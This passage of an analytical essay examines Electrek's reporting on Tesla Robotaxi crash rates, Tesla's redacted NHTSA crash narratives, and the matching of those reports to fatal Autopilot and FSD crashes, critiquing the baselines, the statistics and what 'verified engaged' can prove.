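| February 2026 | 14 | 800,000 | 57,100 | 8.8 times | 3.5 times |

The two baselines come from Electrek's January article, *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans*. Lambert gave 500,000 miles as the average distance between police-reported crashes for human drivers. Including an estimate of unreported crashes lowered the figure to about 200,000 miles, which implies that three in five crashes are not reported to the police. The headline used the lower ratio, but Lambert also wrote that the Robotaxis were "nearly an order of magnitude worse" than human drivers, which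 is true only against the police-reported baseline.

In February, Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ adds 5 more crashes in Austin in a month* (2026) raised the headline figure to four times worse. The crash rate had barely moved, but Lambert had changed the baseline to 229,000 miles, Tesla's own estimate of how far an average American drives between minor collisions. The count of 14 crashes is reliable, and Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) reports the same number from the federal data.

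The mileage is much less certain. In January, Lambert read a chart in Tesla's earnings report as showing about 500,000 miles through November. In a February passage quoted by DSHR's Blog (2026), he put the total through November at roughly 700,000 paid miles and extrapolated to 800,000 by mid-January. With 700,000 miles, the January estimate would have been one crash per 78,000 miles, or 2.6 times the rate implied by the 200,000-mile baseline.

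The later figures are also hard to reconcile. Tesla had reported 250,000 miles in October, so the fleet would have driven 450,000 miles in little more than a month and then only 100,000 in the next six weeks. At the faster pace, it would have passed 1.2 million miles by mid-January, with one crash per 88,000 miles. If "paid miles" excludes driving without customers, the estimates also include crashes from that driving but not the miles.

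The crash rate is also uncertain because it is based on only 14 crashes. Over 800,000 miles, the 95% confidence interval runs from one crash per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000. Even the lowest crash rate in that range is higher than any of Lambert's baselines for human drivers, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Differences in what counts as a crash are a bigger problem for the comparison.

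### Why the baselines don't fit

SGO reports for automated systems include contacts that a human driver would rarely report, such as a Robotaxi tire touching a curb at 2 mph. The police would almost never learn of the same bump by a human driver, and even an estimate of unreported crashes may leave it out.

In the autumn of 2025, Lambert's Electrek counted 1,267 SGO reports for Waymo in 125 million driverless miles, or one crash per 98,600 miles. By the method Lambert applied to Tesla, Waymo's cars would crash five times as often as human drivers on the police-reported baseline and twice as often on the broader one. Yet Lambert wrote in January that Waymo's crash rate was well below human averages. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, likewise credits Waymo's fleet with 80% fewer injury crashes. These claims are consistent with Electrek's count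 only if SGO reports include many minor incidents that the human figures miss, and in that case the ratios for Tesla are inflated as well.

Another flaw in the 500,000-mile baseline is that it appears to divide all miles driven by the number of crashes, so a two-car collision counts once even though two drivers crashed. Lambert's Robotaxi rate counts every crash involving a Robotaxi. If all human crashes involved two cars, the comparable baseline would be one crash per 250,000 miles for each driver, and "9 times higher" would become 4.5. Lambert also compared a city taxi service with driving on all kinds of road, a mismatch he had criticized in Tesla's reports.

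The comparison with Waymo is fairer because both companies report under the same order. On the February figures, Robotaxis crashed about 1.7 times as often as Waymo's cars, though Tesla's crash count is small and the uncertainty in its rate is just wide enough to include Waymo's. But Waymo's cars had no safety monitor, and nobody outside Tesla knows how many Robotaxi crashes the monitors prevented. Lambert repeatedly stressed this point, and it is the best reason to think the published record makes Tesla's software look safer than it is. In March 2026, Electrek called on Tesla to disclose full mileage and intervention data or accept that people would judge the service by the available data.

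### The 17 released narratives

In May 2026, Tesla refiled its ADS reports without the redactions. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* summarizes every narrative from July 2025 to March 2026. The right-hand column below covers the nine crashes behind Lambert's January estimate.

| What happened | All 17 crashes | The nine in January's estimate |
|---|---|---|
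| Another road user hit a Robotaxi that was stopped or creeping forward | 7 | 4 |
| A dog ran into a moving Robotaxi, or a car reversed into one | 2 | 2 |
| The automated system drove into an object or a parked truck | 5 | 2 |
| A remote operator drove into an object | 2 | 1 |
| A tire punctured and then touched a curb as the car pulled over | 1 | 0 |

Some of Lambert's earlier descriptions were wrong. In January he had written that "a Tesla robotaxi hit a cyclist". According to the narrative, the Robotaxi was stopped at a red light when a pedicab, a pedal-powered taxi, clipped its mirror while passing. He had also listed a "rear collision while backing", but the other car was reversing, not the Robotaxi.

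The redactions misled others too. In February, Lambert had noticed that Tesla had changed its report on a July crash to show a hospitalization. Gioino described the crash as a Robotaxi's "right turn crash into an SUV", but according to the narrative, the SUV ran into the back of the Robotaxi, which was creeping forward at 2 mph while giving way to traffic. The safety monitor later reported pain and sought a medical evaluation.

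Tesla wrote these accounts, as other companies write theirs, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked them. But they are specific, and several are unflattering to Tesla.

Lambert conceded that most of the crashes were not the automated system's fault, and said that Electrek had always suspected this about many of them. The January article said that Tesla was clearly not responsible for "some", but neither its headline nor its comparison with human drivers accounted for this. In seven of the 17 crashes, either the system or a Tesla remote operator drove into something.

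It would be unfair to drop the blameless crashes from Tesla's total and leave the human baseline alone, because human drivers also get hit while waiting at red lights. According to the narratives, the system or a remote operator drove into something in six of February's 14 crashes. That is one such crash per 133,000 miles, only 1.7 times the rate implied by Tesla's 229,000-mile baseline. But if human drivers were blameless in half of their minor collisions, the baseline for the other half would be one per 458,000 miles, and the ratio would be 3.4, not far below the original 4. Excluding blameless crashes on both sides therefore might not help Tesla much. It also requires deciding who was to blame, which isn't always clear. Lambert suggested that overly cautious driving may contribute to cars being rear-ended, as in the July crash with the SUV.

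Lambert was most concerned about the remote operators. In both of their crashes, the safety monitor had asked for help with a stopped car. One operator then drove up a curb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, causing a minor injury, and the other hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that remote staff at other services typically advise the software rather than drive the cars. Lambert argued that such crashes are a problem for a company that wants to remove its safety monitors.

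Lambert also criticized the system's handling of small or unusual obstacles. It had hit a metal chain, a trailer hitch, a pole, a curb and the bed of a parked tow truck, all at 18 mph or less and without injuries. He suspected that radar and ultrasonic sensors could have helped. That is plausible for the pole and the curb, which the cars hit while reversing, but the crash narratives don't show why the system failed to avoid them.

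Lambert called the months of secrecy a "self-inflicted wound", and the nine crashes in his January estimate support this, since in six of them someone or something else had run into the Robotaxi. In January he had contrasted Tesla with Waymo. A Waymo car had just struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, and the company promptly explained that the child had run out from behind an SUV and that the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact.

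The release also weakens Tesla's case for secrecy, because Tesla chose to publish 17 crash narratives about a month after a judge accepted that publishing such narratives would harm the company competitively. The narratives in its Level 2 reports, which the Washington Post had sued to obtain, stayed redacted.

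## Matching redacted reports to fatal crashes, from September 2026

Lambert tried to work out which crashes the sealed Level 2 reports describe. On 1 September 2026 he launched Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, a running list of fatal crashes that Tesla had reported to NHTSA as involving one of its driver-assistance systems. According to Lambert, the public accounts of these crashes never mentioned Autopilot or FSD.

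### How much Tesla withholds

By Lambert's count, Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 Level 2 crash reports, about 85% of the industry's total, and has withheld the narrative in 99.9% of them. In Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* (2026), he described merging NHTSA's latest file with its archive and keeping only the newest version of each report, which left 3,763 separate Tesla crashes. At those percentages, about four of them have a readable narrative, and all other carmakers together would have filed roughly 660 reports.

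These percentages come from Electrek's analysis of NHTSA's public file. The fields Lambert describes as redacted match the three listed in NHTSA's 2025 letter to Tesla. He says the redaction rate has held every year since 2019. He must mean the years in which the crashes happened, because the order dates from June 2021.

GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold essentially none of their crash narratives, according to Electrek. In July, Lambert called Tesla the only automaker hiding what happened in nearly all of its crashes, but he later wrote that it was one of "only a few". His narrower claim, that no other company with many reports redacts them all, is consistent with both statements.

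### How the matching works

Tesla's public reports still show the city, state, month, vehicle, type of road, speed before the crash and crash time. The time is in Coordinated Universal Time, so Lambert first converts it to local time and compares it with the time police gave. He then checks the city, vehicle and fatal outcome against police and press accounts, and looks for any other crash that month that would fit. For matched crashes, he files public-records requests with the agencies that investigated, asking among other things whether police received Tesla's raw data or only the company's interpretation of it.

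Tesla logged a fatal crash with a motorcycle in Moraine, Ohio, at 00:09 UTC, or 8:09 p.m. local time. Police had put the crash at about 8:15 p.m., and Electrek found no other fatal motorcycle crash there that month. News outlets called the car a sedan and none had identified it as a Tesla, while Tesla's report lists a Model X, which is an SUV. The match is still convincing because the time, place and type of crash agree so closely.

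The reported times don't always agree. For a crash in Batavia, Illinois, Tesla logged 12:54 UTC, which is 7:54 a.m. local time, but police said it happened at about 4:19 p.m. Lambert disclosed the discrepancy in Electrek's *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* and relied on the other details. Both accounts describe a fatal crash in the same city and month, in which a Model Y turned left into a pickup truck. A second crash like that is unlikely, so this match is probably right too.

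The crash in Vineland, New Jersey, is a better test because Lambert picked it out before NHTSA published Tesla's report on it. At about 8:31 a.m. on 22 August 2026, a Tesla heading south on Route 55 ran off the left side of the road, crossed the grass median and hit a tree. It then slid into the northbound lanes and struck an SUV, killing its 68-year-old driver. 6abc's *1 dead, 2 others injured following crash on Route 55* (2026), published the next day, reported that, according to police, the Tesla's driver had lost control.

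Lambert saw the crash in the news and flagged it as missing from the federal data. The next NHTSA release included it. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* that Tesla had identified the car as a 2021 Model Y and marked its driver-assistance system "Verified Engaged".

Lambert started from the crash, so he was less likely to be fooled by a coincidence than someone who starts from a redacted report and searches the news for a crash to fit it. The strength of the Vineland case as evidence for his method also depends on how many other crashes he flagged never appeared in NHTSA's file, and the investigation's main page doesn't give that number. NHTSA updates the file only once a month, so the delay itself isn't suspicious.

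Before Lambert, others had used the federal reports to count deaths. Tesla Deaths' *Every Tesla Accident Resulting in Death*, an independent tally that draws on them, listed 65 deaths involving Autopilot by November 2025, two of them with FSD in use. Lambert connects the reports to crashes that, by his account, nobody had publicly linked to the software.

### The cases

In Clute, Texas, a 23-year-old man died on 20 May 2026 when his Model 3 left the road, went through a park fence, hit the buildings of an empty swimming pool and caught fire. Police initially thought he had suffered a medical episode. Tesla's report, which Lambert describes in Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash*, lists the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed as 104 mph on a street.

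Lambert wrote that the software might have contributed to the crash or might have had no role in it. Neither system normally drives at anything like 104 mph on a residential street, which suggests that the driver pressed the accelerator. The driver might have done so involuntarily during a medical emergency, in which case the police theory and Tesla's data would both be right. Lambert also considered that the speed could be wrong, because companies supply that figure themselves and he has found it inconsistent at times.

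At about 9:25 p.m. on 6 October 2025, in Lake Mary, Florida, a 2020 Model 3 was stopped in the center lane of Interstate 4 when a truck clipped it from behind and pushed it into a second truck. The Tesla's 43-year-old driver died. The Florida Highway Patrol said it did not know why the car had stopped. Tesla's report lists a speed of 0 mph and, again, "Verified Engaged".

In Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*, Lambert called phantom braking, in which the software brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, "an obvious candidate". He also said a medical emergency was possible. Tesla's software is designed to slow the car to a stop when a driver no longer responds to its warnings, so the same record could fit either a malfunction or a safety feature working as intended.

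The investigation's main page listed six more cases as of 15 October 2026:

| Place | What happened | System status and speed in Tesla's report |
|---|---|---|
| Mesa, Arizona | A vehicle hit a stationary Model 3 from behind on a freeway at 3 a.m., killing the Tesla's driver | Verified engaged, 0 mph |
| Batavia, Illinois | A Model Y turning left hit a pickup, killing a passenger in the Tesla | Verified engaged, 24 mph |
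| Moraine, Ohio | A Model X killed a motorcyclist at an intersection | Verified engaged |
| Buena Vista Township, New Jersey | A Model 3 ran a stop sign and killed another car's driver | Verified engaged, 4 mph |
| Vinemont, Alabama | A Model Y left the road, hit two trees and caught fire, killing a woman | Verified engaged, 55 mph |
| Pattonsburg, Missouri | A Model Y left an interstate and hit a guardrail, killing its driver | Reported engaged, 73 mph |

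The cases drew some outside coverage. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) discussed Lake Mary and Mesa together and noted that Tesla's file with the Dutch authorities is also sealed. On 18 November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported that an ongoing investigation had identified three more such crashes in the US.

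Neither Tesla nor NHTSA appears to have responded publicly to the matches as of early December 2026. Lambert told Batavia's police that Tesla's report listed the system as engaged. They replied that the crash was still under investigation and that the county prosecutor's office was reviewing it.

### What "verified engaged" proves

Lambert treats "Verified Engaged" as confirmation that the system was on in the crash. Under NHTSA's order, it means only that the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. At 104 mph, a car covers almost nine-tenths of a mile in that time. The driver in Clute could have switched the system off well before leaving the road, and Tesla would still have had to report the crash. Some of the matched crashes may count as manual driving in Tesla's safety report, which uses a window of only five seconds.

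Motorhead found five Tesla Robotaxi crashes in which, according to Tesla's own narratives, a remote human operator was driving at the time. Tesla had marked all five "verified engaged". Those reports concern an automated driving system, but if Tesla can use that entry when a human is driving, the entry can't establish on its own that the software was driving in Vineland or Lake Mary.

A report without the "verified" label is even weaker evidence. The main page describes Pattonsburg as "reported engaged", and in his Clute article Lambert ranks "reported" below "verified". Early reports under the order can be wrong. In 2022, Ford reported a fatal pickup crash and later determined that the truck didn't have Ford's driver-assistance system, according to Fortune (2022).

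Even if the system was on at impact, it may not have caused the deaths, as Lambert acknowledged in several articles, including the one on Pattonsburg. In one of the crashes he matched in September, in Upper Marlboro, Maryland, a Tesla turned left across the path of a motorcycle. Two people on the motorcycle and a passenger in the Tesla died. Maryland State Police said the Tesla had failed to yield, but investigators also believed that a third vehicle had struck the motorcycle's passenger after the first collision and driven away.

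Lambert is less careful in his headlines about which system was on. His headline on the Batavia crash says Tesla "confirms Full Self-Driving was active", but Tesla had confirmed only that one of its systems was engaged and had redacted the software version that would show which. In the article, Lambert wrote that the car was "in all likelihood" running FSD, and the investigation's main page says the car's left turn across traffic "points to" FSD. He reasoned that basic Autopilot can't make such a turn.

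That inference assumes the system was on during the turn. If the driver had used Autopilot along the main road, then taken over a few seconds before the intersection and turned by hand, Tesla's report would look the same. Lambert asked whether the software or the driver had made the turn. The car's age is some further evidence for FSD, because the 2026 Model Y may have been ordered after Tesla dropped Autopilot from new cars in January 2026, but it could equally have been ordered slightly earlier.

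The stop sign in Buena Vista Township is weaker evidence. Lambert said it pointed to FSD, and the logged speed of 4 mph suggests the car had slowed for the intersection. But one would also expect a failure to stop from basic Autopilot, which isn't built to handle intersections, or from a driver who had just taken over. The headline of Electrek's *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* names both systems, which is closer to what the record supports.

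In the Autopilot investigation it closed in 2024, NHTSA sorted crashes by how they happened and identified 211 in which the front of a Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path. Thirteen of them were fatal. The agency concluded that Autopilot's design before a December 2023 recall had not done enough to keep drivers engaged. It could reach that conclusion because it had evidence from many crashes about what drivers and cars were doing before impact. The public reports Lambert uses contain almost none of that evidence.

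### What disclosure changed in Katy, Texas

On 19 June 2026, a Model 3 failed to turn at the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police he had the self-driving software on. NHTSA opened a special investigation within days, one of nearly 50 it has opened into Tesla crashes since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). By early July the driver faced charges, and the headline of Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *Tesla Driver Charged Over Deadly Crash Into Home While Using Autopilot Mode* (2026) still linked the crash to the software.

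Tesla said that FSD had been on but that the driver had floored the accelerator, taking the car to 73 mph. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, then published preliminary findings in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). Based on data recovered from the car, it reported that the driver had engaged FSD and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was going faster than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. Condon (2026), in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room*, wrote that these findings suggested the software was not to blame. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

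From only the fields that Tesla leaves public, the Katy and Clute crashes would both appear to be fatal crashes at very high speed on a street, with the system engaged. The pedal data completely changed the likely explanation for the Katy crash. Lambert takes Katy as evidence that Tesla releases details when they favor the company and seals them otherwise. But Tesla also sealed Robotaxi narratives that helped its case, so a redaction isn't good evidence that a report contains something damaging.

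Removing the redactions would also settle less than Lambert sometimes implies. The software version would show whether Autopilot or FSD was on, and the narrative might show whether the driver had taken over. But the narrative is a few sentences written by Tesla, and it might not explain why a car stopped on an interstate. To find that out, investigators would need the underlying data, including pedal use, warnings to the driver and video, which is why Lambert asks in his records requests what police received.

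### The "record month"

*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reported in September that Tesla's monthly crash count had risen from 135 in March to 207 in May, 209 in June and 236 in July. Four of the July crashes killed a total of seven people. Electrek's counts for January to June rose from 180 in 2022 to 261 in 2023, 269 in 2024, 476 in 2025 and 826 in 2026.

The rise since March is too large to be chance. If crashes are independent, the difference between counts of 135 and 236 has a standard error of √(135 + 236), or about 19, and the actual difference is 101. July's lead over June could easily be chance, since the difference is 27 and its standard error is 21. July is also a day longer.

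NHTSA's first figures for the newest months are also incomplete. A later release raised Electrek's figure for May from 68 crashes to 207. Lambert still gave 207 in September, so most late reports seem to arrive quickly, and July's figure may not change much either.

Crashes can increase without driving becoming more dangerous per mile if people drive more miles. Drivers using FSD covered about 14 million miles a day at the start of 2026 and 29 million by late April, according to Electrek. At a constant crash rate, that increase in mileage would double the number of FSD crashes. The monthly crash count for both systems combined rose by 75% between March and July. If their combined mileage rose by 50% over those months, the crash rate went up by 17%. If the mileage doubled, the rate fell by 13%. Tesla doesn't publish combined monthly mileage for the two systems, so outsiders can't tell which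 estimate is closer.

Lambert largely accepts this. He wrote on the investigation's main page that Tesla probably has more driver-assistance mileage than any other carmaker, so having more crashes is "not necessarily a problem", though he found the monthly records worrying. In July he wrote that the crash rate per mile might be falling. But in the same article he blamed drivers' growing complacency and said the data show that this complacency produces record numbers of crashes. The counts can't show that because they don't record how attentive drivers were.

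Motorhead went further in November, arguing that crashes had grown faster than miles. It counted 950 Tesla driver-assistance crashes with airbag deployments from January to September 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. Limiting the count to airbag crashes makes the two years easier to compare, but the total combines Autopilot and FSD crashes, so dividing it by FSD's mileage wouldn't give a crash rate for either system. Better reporting may also explain some of the increase, if Tesla's fix for the data problem that delayed its reports lets it find crashes it would once have missed.
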